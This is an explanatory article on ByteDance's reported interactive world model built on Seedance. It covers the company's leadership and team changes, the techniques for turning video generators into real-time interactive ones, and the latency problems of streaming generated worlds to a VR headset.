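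Zhang's use of ByteDance's money is better evidence that he cared about headsets. The Information reported that ByteDance engineers were secretly developing augmented reality glasses in 2020, and that Zhang bought Pico the next year for 9 billion yuan (about US$1.3 billion), outbidding the Chinese technology group Tencent. According to 字母榜, the business magazine Caixin wrote that he went to Weifang himself to negotiate and made it clear at the meeting that he wanted to buy. An executive quoted in KrASIA's *Pico's odyssey* estimated that Pico was worth around 3 billion yuan at the time, a third of the price.

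Zhang's remarks in the summer of 2026 probably explain why the model is based on Seedance. At a Seed staff meeting in late July, he reportedly singled out Seedance as unusual in the market and technically ahead. 字母榜's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (2026) adds that he encouraged Seed to make models with a character of their own instead of following other leading models. Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* says he told Seed, perhaps at the same meeting, to give up some short-term gains and not to climb leaderboards by training on rivals' output.

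Liang was blunter when he addressed the whole company as chief executive on 6 August. He placed Seedance at the technological frontier but said ByteDance's language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Caixin Global's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026). A world model built on Seedance would let ByteDance start from the one kind of AI in which it leads. That is a plausible motive for Zhang, but he did not mention a world model in any of his reported remarks from July. 字母榜 made the connection after Bloomberg's story appeared.

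### Robots and games

Wu Yonghui runs Seed. He came from Google, where he had worked for 17 years and been one of the main researchers on its Gemini models, according to Osawa and Victor in *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*. In 2026 Wu told Seed to release at least one world model by the end of the year. KrASIA's translation of the 36Kr report says he wanted its performance benchmarked against Genie 3, but 字母榜 says he wanted it to match Genie 3, which is a harder target.

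ByteDance had started late on world models. Zhou Chang, who joined from Alibaba in 2024, led the research, but the company thought that neither the technology nor the market was clear and that winning in video was more urgent. After the Lunar New Year in 2026, Seed merged its two robot groups under Zhou. It also set up a 3D simulation group for entertainment and games. Fan Haoqi, a former Meta researcher, leads that group and reported to Zhou.

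The robot group works on vision-language-action models, which take a camera picture and an instruction and output a movement. If the instruction is to put a cup in the sink, the model uses the picture to determine how the robot's arm should move. A world model for games does nearly the reverse, turning a movement into a picture.

A robot's model therefore has to predict accurately, because a bad prediction can break a real cup, but it doesn't have to draw the kitchen, which already exists. In a game, the cup only has to fall convincingly, but the model also has to generate the whole kitchen around it, fast enough to keep up with the player. The training data differ too. Ordinary video shows plenty of falling cups, but it doesn't record the forces and joint angles of an arm that picked one up, so developers have to collect those records with real robots or produce them in simulation.

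ByteDance wants both. A former Seed researcher told 36Kr that ByteDance's robots had mostly done transport and industrial handling, but that the company sees humanoid robots as a field it must enter. 李 reports that ByteDance also led a 1 billion yuan funding round for the robotics company 自变量机器人.

### Fan's group or the Seedance team?

Bloomberg's story lists live streams, dramas and games as uses, which fit Fan's group because it works on entertainment and games. But Bloomberg's sources also said the model builds on Seedance, and 36Kr described a separate plan for the Seedance team in 2026. 36Kr calls it "dynamic generation", meaning video whose content and plot users can change in real time by giving instructions. 字母榜 noted that this is close to a world model.

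No report names the team building the model, but there are two candidates. The phrase "built on Seedance" suggests the Seedance team, and "three-dimensional world" slightly suggests Fan's. The two teams may also be working together, since Zhou was once responsible for both.

Zhou has since reportedly left to found a company in physical AI, which covers robots and other machines that act in the real world. 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) attributes this to a 31 October report by the outlet Z Finance. Five days earlier, a person close to ByteDance had denied that he was leaving, and the company did not comment on the Z Finance report. Some caution is warranted because a Seed insider quoted in 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* said that Zhou had wanted to leave before and changed his mind within two weeks each time.

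Zhou's influence had already been shrinking. In August Seed reorganised its foundation-model team and created four new departments (see also TechNode, *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans*, 2026). According to 钛媒体, Zhou's original group, which worked on image-understanding models, became part of the language-model organisation. More of his work went to Zeng Yan, who joined ByteDance straight from university in 2021 and did much of the key work on Seedance 2.0.

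According to 钛媒体, when the Seedance team was planning its next model at the end of 2025, some of Zeng's colleagues wanted to try 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) first. Zeng insisted on at least 200 billion, and Wu and Zhou backed her. The commentary concludes that she rose because she shares Zhang's faith in scale. That's a guess about Zhang's preferences, and five years of good results would explain her promotions just as well.

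If the Seedance team is building the reported model, Zhou's exit may do little harm, because Zeng was already taking over. The exit would hurt Fan's group more, because it would lose the manager who connected it to Wu. Z Finance expected someone from the TikTok team to take over Zhou's work but didn't name anyone.

In the autumn, Huang Wenhao, who was in charge of evaluating Seed's models, also left. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026) counts him among several senior researchers to leave within a year. In August, the start-up publication 小饭桌, in *世界模型赛道挤满字节旧部* (2026), counted more than ten key people who had left ByteDance since 2023 for work related to world models, some of whom now run competitors.

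### An eight-figure budget for data

Several people told 36Kr that ByteDance budgets more for world models' training data than for that of any other type of model, including text, coding and video. They put the 2026 budget at eight figures in yuan, or roughly US$1.5 million to US$15 million. It covers robot data, long video and 3D material, so the reported model can only have received part of it.

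A data supplier told 36Kr that ByteDance spends three to four times as much on such data as other companies. This is a single source, and the supplier probably knows its own orders best, so it may underestimate spending by competitors that record their own data or buy it elsewhere.

Even the upper end is small for a company that had just arranged a US$30 billion loan, and the computing needed to train and run a world model costs far more. The figure is more useful as a sign of priority, and one person close to Seed said world models rank first in overall investment, with coding second.

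ByteDance buys video data even though it owns Douyin. Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist whom 李 interviewed, offered a likely reason. ByteDance has enormous amounts of footage and knows how users behave in its apps, but it lacks data on physical interaction from robots and virtual reality. Guo also considered its experience with physics simulation and 3D algorithms comparatively weak.

Despite the spending, Wu repeatedly said in internal meetings that world models and robotics were below expectations, according to a person close to Seed. Another member of Seed said that ByteDance was about 10% behind the best systems in tests in early 2026. 字母榜 suggested that this might be why Zhang stepped in. The timing fits, since 36Kr's report came out in June and Bloomberg's in September. But Bloomberg didn't say when Zhang got involved, so he may have been pushing the project before Wu complained.

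### Turning the flywheel

Zhang hopes to build a flywheel from ByteDance's models, cloud, content platforms and headsets. Bloomberg's sources didn't say what each unit would do. In 字母榜's account, Seed would generate the worlds and Volcano Engine would supply the computing. The creative apps 剪映 (the Chinese version of CapCut) and 即梦 would make worlds easy to create, Douyin would bring them to an audience through streams and short dramas, and Pico would let people enter them.

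In a flywheel, each turn makes the next one easier. For example, a studio could make an interactive drama that Douyin recommends to millions of people. Some of them might buy a headset to see it from inside, and the bigger audience would attract more studios. Seed could also learn from what users do in the generated worlds, the kind of interaction data Guo said ByteDance lacks. The weak point is the cost of computing, which every visitor needs for as long as they stay. More visitors would mean more losses unless somebody pays for it.

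ByteDance has already failed to start such a loop in coding. It let its business teams use other companies' coding models, and many avoided Seed's model because it wasn't good enough. Even Trae, ByteDance's own programming tool, initially used models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. Seed therefore received little feedback from real use, and one of 36Kr's sources blamed this for Seed's slow progress in coding. ByteDance now requires several departments to use Seed's models.

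The first version of an interactive world model will probably be flawed as well, so Douyin's managers would have little reason to show it to their viewers, and Pico's would have little reason to build a headset launch around it. Wu can't order either group to use the model, but Zhang probably can. This is the best argument that his involvement matters, and it matches the work Bloomberg's sources described.

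Computing power is another reason for Zhang's involvement. 钛媒体, citing the Chinese outlet 晚点, says that even ByteDance no longer has enough to support many lines of research at once and is concentrating on a few. The company is unlikely to drop a project that its founder wants.

字母榜 adds that Zhang's real talent is turning technology into products. He didn't invent recommendation algorithms, but ByteDance made them usable with a swipe of the thumb, and world models need something equally simple. He may be able to do it again, but the first time he was running the company every day, and in the 2021 letter he admitted that he sometimes struggled to follow technical discussions.

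Google's experience suggests that a world model can do well without being a founder's priority. In September 字母榜 wrote that after co-founder Sergey Brin returned to hands-on AI work, Google shifted its focus to Gemini and somewhat neglected Genie. Seven weeks later Google released Genie 4.

Pico is a less encouraging precedent because Zhang chose it himself. ByteDance put about 20 billion yuan into the business, including the purchase price, then cut it back sharply after two years and two months, according to *Pico's odyssey*. The decision may not have been Zhang's, since he had given up the chief executive's job by then, but his early enthusiasm for Pico didn't prevent the cuts.

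钛媒体 repeats a foreign media report that Zhang is also leading work on a model with 10 trillion parameters. It also cites remarks to AI staff, reported on 12 November, in which he said that ByteDance would catch up with the leading models in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest and that Seed still trains on too little data. A few days before those remarks were reported, 字母榜 argued that large technology companies now treat world models as a small bet they can abandon quickly if it fails. A small bet doesn't sound like the project Bloomberg described in September, but no later report says how much computing power Zhang is still giving it.

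## How can a video generator become a world that responds?

ByteDance has not published the design of the reported model, but researchers there and elsewhere have described how to turn an ordinary video generator into one that reacts to its user. A model built on Seedance would probably go through most of the same steps. The most useful guide is a paper from Seed, *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its method, AAPT, converted one of ByteDance's video models into one that streams video and takes commands while it runs. No source connects AAPT to the reported model, so the paper shows what ByteDance could do in mid-2025, but not what it was building a year later.

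### Shrinking the video

A model that generates 736 by 416 pixel video at 24 frames a second has to produce more than 7 million pixels for each second of video. Most of these are easy to predict, because a kitchen wall, for example, looks much the same across neighboring pixels and frames. Video generators therefore work on a compressed version. One network, the encoder, turns the video into a coarse grid of numbers, and another, the decoder, turns the grid back into pixels. Researchers call the grid for one short stretch of video a latent frame.

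In the AAPT model, each position in the grid stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels across four frames. Each latent frame has 92 by 52 positions, so the generator fills in 4,784 positions instead of 1.2 million pixels for every four frames of video, although each position holds several numbers.

The model generates four frames at once, which makes it faster but less responsive, because a command can affect only the next group of four. At 24 frames a second, a new group starts every sixth of a second. The decoder also takes time, so Lin and colleagues trained a smaller one that runs nearly three times as fast, and saw no loss of quality.

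### Why a clip can't take instructions

*Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a diffusion model with two linked branches, one for pictures and one for sound, and Seedance 2.5 is probably a diffusion model too. In training, such a model receives real videos mixed with random noise and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise, usually over dozens of steps, until a clip remains.

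At each step the model works on the whole clip. Every part influences every other part through an operation called attention, which compares positions in the clip and passes information between them. Later moments can therefore influence earlier ones, which helps with storytelling. If an actor has to leave through a door at the end, the model can make them glance at it beforehand. But this also means the model can't finish the first second of the clip before the last.

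A user who turns left ten seconds into a 30-second clip therefore has to wait for a new one. Generating the video in shorter pieces reduces the wait but doesn't remove it. MAGI-1, which generates 24 frames at a time, had a latency of 7 seconds in ByteDance's comparison, even with eight data-centre chips.

### One frame after another

An interactive generator has to be autoregressive, which means that it produces video piece by piece, with each piece depending only on what came before. Let xₜ be frame t and aₜ the user's action just before it. The probability of a video of n frames, given the actions, is then

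p(x₁, …, xₙ | a₁, …, aₙ) = ∏ₜ₌₁ⁿ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ)

The symbol ∏ stands for the product of the terms for t = 1 to n. Each term is the probability of one frame, given all earlier frames and the actions up to that moment. In the kitchen, the frame in which the cup starts to slide depends on the push and on the earlier frames that show where the cup stood. The model can draw it before the user decides whether to turn away two seconds later. The formula's only real assumption is that later actions don't affect earlier frames, which is also true in a real kitchen.

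To make their model work this way, Lin and colleagues changed the attention so that each latent frame draws only on itself and earlier frames. They then retrained the model to predict the next latent frame. The change in attention also saves computation. Intermediate results for past frames no longer change when new frames arrive, so the model can store and reuse them. Engineers call this store a KV cache, and chatbots use one too, to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new word.

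A cache that kept everything would fill the chip's memory and slow the model down. The AAPT model keeps the last 30 latent frames, which cover five seconds, along with the user's text and the first frame. It also receives its newest latent frame directly as an input. When the researchers blanked out that input, the model could no longer produce large movements.

### From 50 steps to one

Frame-by-frame generation is still too slow for real-time use if each frame takes dozens of denoising steps. SkyReels-V2, another model in ByteDance's comparison, uses 50 by default. At the reported latency of 50 milliseconds, each of those steps would have 1 millisecond. With four steps, each would have 12.5 milliseconds, and a single step could take all 50. In practice the steps would have less time, because the decoder needs some of it and the network may too.

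One millisecond is far too short for a large model. The AAPT model, which has 8 billion parameters, needs about 160 milliseconds for each group of four frames, even though it uses only one step.

Developers cut the number of steps by distillation, which trains a fast model, the student, to reproduce the results of a slower one, the teacher. *Seed3D 2.0* (2026), a ByteDance paper on generating 3D objects, describes a simple version in which the student learns to do in one step what the teacher does in two. The developers repeat this in rounds, each halving the number of steps, so five rounds would take a model from 32 steps to one.

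The last few halvings usually make the video less sharp. Many frames could plausibly come next, and a student that has to generate one in a single step tends to produce their blurry average. Lin and colleagues also got blurry pictures from distillation alone. They then added adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated video from real video, and the generator learns to produce video that the discriminator classifies as real. Blur makes generated frames easier to detect, so the generator has to produce sharper ones.

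According to *AAD-1* (2026), this kind of training becomes unstable for a one-step model because its early output is so far from real video that errors compound once it continues from its own frames. The method therefore first uses a different form of distillation to get a stable one-step generator, then adds the discriminator. Other developers use a few more steps. *Vidu S1* (2026) reports an average of 42 frames a second with three steps on Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards, for video of talking characters 540 pixels high.

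ByteDance may also have to make the model smaller. Zeng Yan's minimum for the next Seedance model, 200 billion parameters, is 25 times the size of the AAPT model. If Seedance 2.5 is close to that size, a real-time version would need either a much smaller student model or many chips for each user.

### Training on generated frames

Developers can train a next-frame model on real previous frames. In use, the model has only the frames it generated, and these contain small errors. Suppose the brightness should stay constant, but each latent frame comes out 0.5% brighter than the last. The AAPT model produces six latent frames a second, so the picture would be 35% too bright after ten seconds and six times as bright as it should be after a minute. Real errors are less regular, but they build up in a similar way, until faces change and walls bend.

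Lin and colleagues tried adversarial training with real previous frames as input, but the model drifted badly within a few frames. They suspect that such training works for language models because words come from a fixed vocabulary, so a small numerical error usually still produces the right word. A video model outputs continuous values, so every small error carries into the next frame.

The remedy, known as student forcing, was to give the model only a real first frame during training and make it continue from its own output, as it does in use. Training then exposes the model to its own mistakes, and the discriminator penalises it when they are visible.

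Long videos posed a separate problem because unbroken shots in most training collections average only about eight seconds, and very few last a minute. The discriminator offers a way around this because it classifies video as real or generated without needing a correct version for comparison. The researchers had the model generate nearly a minute of video and gave the discriminator segments of up to ten seconds, each overlapping the previous one by one second. In a test on one-minute videos, the model trained this way scored 89.8 for motion and 62.2 for picture quality, compared with 85.9 and 57.9 for a model trained only on ten-second videos.

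### What ByteDance had working in 2025

The finished model generates 24.8 frames a second at 736 by 416 pixels on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, with a latency of 0.16 seconds. On eight H100s, it generates 24.2 frames a second at 1,280 by 720 pixels, with a latency of 0.17 seconds. CausVid, an earlier and smaller model, produced 9.4 frames a second on one H100, with a latency of 1.3 seconds. Training took about a week on 256 H100s, which a company like ByteDance can easily afford. Lin and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference.

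The model can stream for one minute, or 1,440 frames. When the researchers ran it for five minutes, it kept generating video, but with visible faults. Even within a minute, it can fail to keep people and places consistent. The generator has direct access to only the last five seconds, and the discriminator receives only short segments, so neither prevents a kitchen shown at the start from looking different at the end. Single-step generation also leaves defects, which can stay in the scene for a long time because the discriminator penalises sudden changes.

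The latency given in the paper is the time its model needs to generate one group of four frames, which is 0.16 seconds at 24.8 frames a second. Bloomberg's latency figure matches the time for a single frame at 20 frames a second. If ByteDance measured the reported model in the same way, that model probably generates frames one at a time, since groups of four would take 0.2 seconds each. Generating single frames makes a model more responsive but gives up the savings from compressing several frames together. However, Bloomberg's source may have been describing a different measurement.

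### Turning a push into an input

A model can respond to an action only if it receives the action in a form it learned to use in training. For movement through a scene, Lin and colleagues trained a separate version that receives, with each new frame, the change in the camera's position and direction since the previous frame. They supply the change rather than the total distance from the starting point, which could grow without limit as the user walks on.

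A headset constantly measures the position and direction of its wearer's head, so ByteDance could feed those measurements into a model of this kind. Key presses also work once software translates each one into a small camera movement.

Pushing a cup is harder, because the camera may not move. Another version of the AAPT model animates a person to match body poses, but neither version is designed for a user who walks and gestures at the same time. The reported model would have to combine camera and pose control, and it would need examples of what hands do to objects.

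Ordinary videos don't come with a record of anyone's commands. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), which describes how to convert the video model Wan2.2 into an interactive one, gets around this by combining three kinds of training data. Scenes from the Unreal game engine come with exact camera positions, gameplay recordings contain a lot of action, and real videos add variety once software has estimated how their cameras moved. Training starts with camera control, then moves on to memory, events and long autoregressive generation.

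Google's first Genie, from 2024, learned to work out actions from internet videos without labels, as 字母榜 notes. That approach would suit ByteDance, which has a lot of unlabelled footage.

A system must interpret speech before it can use it to control video. *Video = World + Event Stream* (2026) describes a system with two parts. One turns the user's continuous input into speech and descriptions of behaviour, and the other generates matching sound and pictures.

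A headset also needs a separate picture for each eye. *Vidu S2* (2026) explores providing these by generating an ordinary stream and converting it into left-eye and right-eye views as it runs. ByteDance has a stake in Vidu's developer, Shengshu, according to 李, though no source says that the two companies share this technology.

### Remembering the cup

The user knocks the cup to the floor, turns away and looks back ten seconds later. By then the frames that showed the cup falling have left the AAPT model's five-second window. At 1,280 by 720 pixels, those frames would be gone after two and a half seconds, because the researchers had to halve the window to fit the chips' memory. Some information lasts a little longer, because the model computed the frames in the window from older ones. But the model would mostly have to draw a plausible floor, which might not include the cup. *WorldCrafter*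 (2026) makes the general point that streaming and camera control alone can't keep a world consistent over long periods, since neither preserves what has left the window.

Several systems from 2026 therefore add a memory. *ReWorld* (2026) stores selected records of past views and indexes them by camera position, so the model can retrieve them when the camera returns to a place. Its working cache stays within a fixed size however long the session lasts. *Wonder* (2026) lets the history grow but has the model select a small set of relevant pieces for each new frame. Both systems run in real time, and both papers report that places stay consistent when revisited.

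Indexing by position works best for things that don't move. If the model retrieves a view of the table stored before the cup fell, the cup may reappear on the table. To avoid this, the model would have to favour newer records or track the cup separately. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) describes similar problems across the field. Existing systems have shown that long interactive sessions are possible, but they still struggle to recall places from new angles, keep moving characters recognisable and follow new instructions, all at once and in real time.

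### What ByteDance's other models could add

ByteDance has released several models that could each handle part of this task, though it hasn't said it is combining them. Seedance 2.5 would be the starting point, because it has already learned how people, places and light look and move. ByteDance Seed admits that the model's complex motions need to be more physically plausible and that its scenes with several interacting subjects need to be more stable. A faster student model trained from it would probably inherit both weaknesses, and the instability would matter a great deal in a drama or a game.

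*Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recovers three-dimensional geometry from any number of pictures. For each pixel, the model predicts a depth D and a line of sight with starting point t and direction d. The corresponding point in space is P = t + D·d. If the camera is at (0, 0, 0), the line of sight through the cup has direction (0.2, 0, 1), and the depth is 1.5 metres, then the cup is at (0.3, 0, 1.5), or 30 centimetres to the right of the camera and 1.5 metres ahead.

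ByteDance could use Depth Anything 3 to estimate camera movements in its huge stock of ordinary video, and so turn it into training material for camera control. The company could also convert generated frames into a cloud of points that keeps a record of places out of view, or use the model's depth estimates to work out what the second eye should see. On a benchmark that its developers designed, Depth Anything 3 estimated camera positions 35.7% more accurately than the previous best model.

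SeedRealtime could handle conversation. ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026) presents it as a single model that listens, watches and speaks at the same time. If someone asks how to do "this", the model uses their gestures and surroundings to work out what they mean. It can also speak unprompted, for instance when an object it was asked to watch for appears.

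ByteDance does not describe SeedRealtime as generating video, but in an interactive world it could supply a character's voice or turn a spoken request into an instruction for the video model. Google has paired two models in a similar way. According to 字母榜, Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the images Genie 4 generates, breaks a complicated goal into steps and checks whether each step has happened.

### Drawing pixels or building a scene

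A model that generates pixels directly has no list of the objects in its world. The alternative is an explicit 3D scene, which stores the shape, position and surface of every object as data that ordinary graphics software then draws. ByteDance released its tool for this, Seed3D 2.0, in April 2026.

Seed3D 2.0 can build a room from a written description. It uses a language model to decide which objects the room needs and where they go, then generates each object separately and puts it in place. One example in *Seed3D 2.0* is a living room of 6.8 by 4.2 metres with a music area, a film screen and a toy car on the carpet. The system can also divide an object into working parts, such as a cupboard and its doors, and work out how each part turns or slides. It measures how far a door opens by generating a short clip of the door moving with a video model. Another model estimates mass and friction,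 and the system saves the result in a file that physics software can read.

In a scene like this, the cup has coordinates, a weight and some friction with the table. When the user pushes it, physics software calculates the slide and the fall. If the user turns away for an hour, the cup is still on the floor, because its coordinates haven't changed. The pictures for the two eyes match because they come from the same geometry. Once the scene exists, drawing it is routine for a graphics chip.

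The drawback is that the scene can only do what its data allow. A cup that shatters needs fragments, and a character needs a body that can move and a program to control its behaviour. Steam, hair and facial expressions are particularly hard to store as geometry, but a video model can draw them from patterns it learned in training. ByteDance Seed's *Seed3D 1.0 Released* described a similar trade-off, in which simulators based on video generation look photorealistic but lack physical interaction, while those based on traditional graphics handle interaction accurately but lack variety.

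Each approach has its own unsolved problem. Video models get physics wrong. 李 cites Apple-π, a test of physical laws from Nanyang Technological University, on which the best video models scored only 0.473 in July 2026. Its designers concluded that the models mostly match visual patterns and don't reliably keep track of physical states. Explicit scenes are slow to make, and ByteDance Seed's *Seed3D 2.0 Released* (2026) acknowledges that the computing needed to generate 3D objects often limits their large-scale use. However, a user might wait a few seconds for a new spoon, while a video model has to deliver every frame on time.

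The editing in the October demonstration fits an explicit scene slightly better than a pixel generator. Seed3D is designed to produce individual objects like the spoon, and a spoon with a definite shape gives a character something solid to climb. A pixel generator could also have added the spoon, since Genie 3 already let users add objects with a prompt in 2025. But it would have had to keep the spoon's shape steady as the character climbed and the view changed, which is difficult for such models.

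Either approach could produce the door between the room and outer space. Game developers have long linked distant places by storing two scenes, drawing the second inside the door frame and moving the player across at the threshold. A pixel generator could take a new instruction when the user reaches the door, because outer space doesn't have to match anything earlier. It would have trouble only if the user went back and expected to find the same room.

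ByteDance could also combine the two approaches. Seedance 2.5 can generate finished video from what ByteDance calls a clay render, a plain 3D model without surface detail. The render fixes the layout, movements and camera angles. *奥特曼、李飞飞、张一鸣齐押注，3D世界成AI竞赛新战场* (AI价值官, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built a simple Japanese alley in the 3D program Blender, placed two characters in it and planned the shots. Seedance 2.5 then turned the scene into a film.

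An interactive version could use 3D software to keep track of the cup while a fast model related to Seedance draws the kitchen. That would explain how a model built on Seedance could let users climb spoons and go through doors to other places. So far, Seedance 2.5 uses clay renders only to make finished clips, and ByteDance has not shown that it can generate video from them at 20 frames a second.

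## Can a cloud model at 20 frames a second serve a headset?

A wearer could probably look around comfortably in a world that a cloud model generates at 20 frames a second if the headset corrects each picture just before showing it. Walking through that world or touching things in it would work less well, because the headset can't add anything missing from the picture. Cost is also an obstacle.

### From a turn of the head to a new picture

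Suppose the wearer in the kitchen turns left. Sensors measure the head's new position and direction, together called its pose, and the headset sends the pose to a data centre. The model generates a matching picture, which the server compresses and sends back. The headset then decompresses and displays it. *Evaluating Wi-Fi Performance for VR Streaming* (2026) describes the same loop for existing cloud VR, in which the server draws a conventional 3D scene.

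The usual measure of the whole delay is motion-to-photon latency. *Towards Reliable Cloud VR over Wi-Fi 7* (2026) defines it as the time from when the headset measures a pose to when it displays the resulting picture, including both trips over the network. Bloomberg did not say which of these stages the 0.05 seconds covers, and later coverage hasn't clarified this.

The table assumes that the 0.05 seconds (50 milliseconds) is the time needed to generate one frame. The other times are illustrative guesses for a good connection to a fairly close data centre.

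| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Sensors measure the pose | 2 |
| Upload | 10 |
| Wait for the model to finish its current frame | 25 |
| Generation | 50 |
| Compression | 5 |
| Download | 10 |
| Unpacking | 5 |
| Display | 11 |
| **Total** | **118** |

A head turn usually starts while the model is already working on a frame, too late to affect it. The turn has to wait for the next frame, which adds a delay of half a frame on average.

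If the 0.05 seconds covers the whole trip instead, the other stages take 43 milliseconds even without the wait, which leaves 7 for generation. But a model that needs only 7 milliseconds per frame could produce about 140 frames a second, and it would be odd to run it at 20. ByteDance might do so to share each chip among several users. If it doesn't, the 0.05 seconds more likely covers generation alone, and the wearer would experience a delay of more than a tenth of a second.

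*Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between generation time and total delay. It describes a game in which ordinary software keeps track of the world and a video model draws each frame. The model generates a group of four frames in 48 milliseconds, but 112 milliseconds pass between a key press and the first frame that reflects it. All of this runs on one graphics card next to the player, so the delay includes no network time.

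Their work also shows why a model needs some spare speed. One improvement raised the system's speed from 57.7 to 65.8 frames a second and cut the delay from 367 to 121 milliseconds. The game was running at 60 frames a second, so before the improvement, frames were probably arriving faster than the model could process them and forming a queue. A cloud model that can only just manage 20 frames a second could build up the same kind of queue after every brief slowdown.

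In *Generated Reality*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) streamed generated video from a single H100 to a Meta Quest 3, which sent back the positions of the wearer's head and finger joints. The system ran at 11 frames a second, and its delay was 1.4 seconds, mostly because the model generates 12 frames at a time. Even with a delay of 118 milliseconds, ByteDance's model would respond about twelve times as fast.

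### How much delay people tolerate

People notice much shorter delays than these when the whole view has to follow their head movements. The picture lags behind the motion the inner ear senses, so the room seems to sway, and some people feel sick.

*AI Enabled 6G for Semantic Metaverse* (2025) sets a delay limit of 14 milliseconds for wireless VR. It allows up to 2 milliseconds for sensing, 3 for processing the input and 10 for drawing the picture, plus 10 or more for wireless transport, so a system can meet the limit only if most stages finish well below their maximum. Generating one frame in 50 milliseconds would take more than three times the 14-millisecond limit. Xie and colleagues use a slightly looser target of under 20 milliseconds to keep the delay unnoticeable.

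Such limits are somewhat uncertain. Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* that commercial headsets typically have delays of 30 to 60 milliseconds and hide part of them with software, which makes it hard to know what delay test participants experienced. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, therefore built a headset that shows the real world through cameras with a delay of 2 milliseconds, which they could increase.

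The researchers then had a machine throw balls for people to catch with one hand. Participants caught best with a delay of 2 milliseconds and did worse as the delay grew. In a study of 30 people, participants preferred delays of 2 and 14.3 milliseconds to 23 and 29. Catching a real ball is a demanding test because the hand has to meet the ball at its current position while the eyes see an earlier one. The cups in a generated kitchen aren't real, but wearers still feel where their own hands are, so the results suggest that delay could also cause problems when they reach for generated objects.

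Some consumer headsets have delays of 30 to 60 milliseconds, so ByteDance's total delay can exceed 20 milliseconds as long as the company hides the excess as well as those headsets do.

### Correcting the picture on the headset

According to 智东西, Pico's Space Pro refreshes its display 90 times a second, or every 11.1 milliseconds. A model running at 20 frames a second delivers a picture every 50 milliseconds, so each picture has to last for 4.5 refreshes on average. A wearer who turns at 100 degrees a second turns 5 degrees between pictures, which is 200 pixels at the display's 40 pixels per degree. If the headset held each picture until the next one arrived, the scene would turn with the wearer's head and then jump back 200 pixels, 20 times a second.

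Reprojection prevents this by shifting each picture to match the newest head position. Each picture arrives with a record of the pose it was made for. Before every refresh, the headset measures the current pose, calculates how far the head has turned from the recorded one, and moves the picture the opposite way. If the head is turning at 100 degrees a second, the picture moves another 44 pixels at each refresh. The kitchen appears to stay still, and the wearer sees 90 updates a second although the model supplies only 20 pictures.

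The headset needs no information about the scene to handle a turn on the spot, because turning hardly changes which objects hide others. The eyes sit in front of the neck, so they also move sideways, but by less than a centimetre in a 5-degree turn. The calculation is simple enough for the headset's own chip to do without waiting for the network.

The picture must be wider than the headset's field of view, or the wearer will turn past its edge. In the example above, a picture appears 93 milliseconds after the pose is measured, and the next one replaces it 50 milliseconds later. In those 143 milliseconds, a head turning at 100 degrees a second covers about 14 degrees. Adding this margin to both sides of the Space Pro's 105-degree field of view requires a picture about 134 degrees wide. A very fast turn of 300 degrees a second would require about 191 degrees.

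Roboticists have used this approach successfully. *Foveated Compression for Immersive Telepresence Visualization* (2025) describes a robot whose remote operator sees through its cameras. The cameras cover more than 180 degrees, while the headset shows only 108. Software places each frame on the inside of a sphere around the operator, who can look around without waiting for the robot's head to catch up. Operators don't notice the delay unless they move their heads a long way sideways, forwards or back.

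A generated world would need an equally wide view, and Seedance Space already produces 180 degrees, though ByteDance hasn't said how fast. The fast preview model in *OmniRoam* (2026) generates 81 frames of panoramic video in 7 seconds, or nearly 12 a second, while the original model took about five minutes. Twenty frames a second is therefore within reach for a rough panorama.

The headset can also predict the wearer's movement and request a picture for where the head will be when the picture arrives. This works well during a steady turn. *Predictability-Aware Motion Prediction for Edge XR via High-Order Error-State Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes abrupt, irregular movements, which are typical of interactive VR, as harder to predict and understudied. If the wearer stops suddenly during a turn at 100 degrees a second, a prediction 93 milliseconds ahead overshoots by about 9 degrees. Reprojection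 can correct that error too if the picture is wide enough.

### Why leaning and reaching are harder

Sideways movement shifts near objects more than distant ones. A wearer walking sideways at one metre a second moves 5 centimetres between generated frames. A cup half a metre away then shifts by 5.7 degrees, or about 230 pixels. A wall 4 metres away shifts by only 0.7 degrees, or about 30 pixels, so shifting the whole picture by a single amount can't be right for both.

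The headset can correct for this if it knows the depth of each pixel. It turns each pixel into a point in space, then calculates where that point appears from the eye's new position. *You Only Render Once* (2025) notes that this takes one matrix transformation, which a graphics chip can apply to all pixels in parallel. Conventional 3D software produces depth as a by-product, but a video generator would need to produce it along with the picture or rely on a second model such as Depth Anything 3.

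Depth information doesn't reveal hidden surfaces. When the cup shifts 200 pixels further than the wall, it uncovers a strip of wall that no earlier picture showed. The headset has to fill the strip with a guess until the next picture arrives. The same gaps appear when *Vidu S2* shifts parts of a generated picture to make views for the left and right eyes. *Vidu S2* fills them with lightweight processing, which can work for a thin strip of plain wall but would not reveal a person standing behind a door.

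*Streaming Persistent 3D Gaussian Proxies for View-Flexible Remote Rendering* (Siekkinen, Kämäräinen and Alhilal, 2026) compared this kind of correction with a method in which the server sends the viewer's device a simplified 3D copy of the scene and the device draws the view itself. The copy is made of many soft-edged coloured blobs called Gaussians. Correcting pictures worked well when the viewer had moved only slightly but got worse the further the viewer moved, while the quality of the 3D copy stayed stable.

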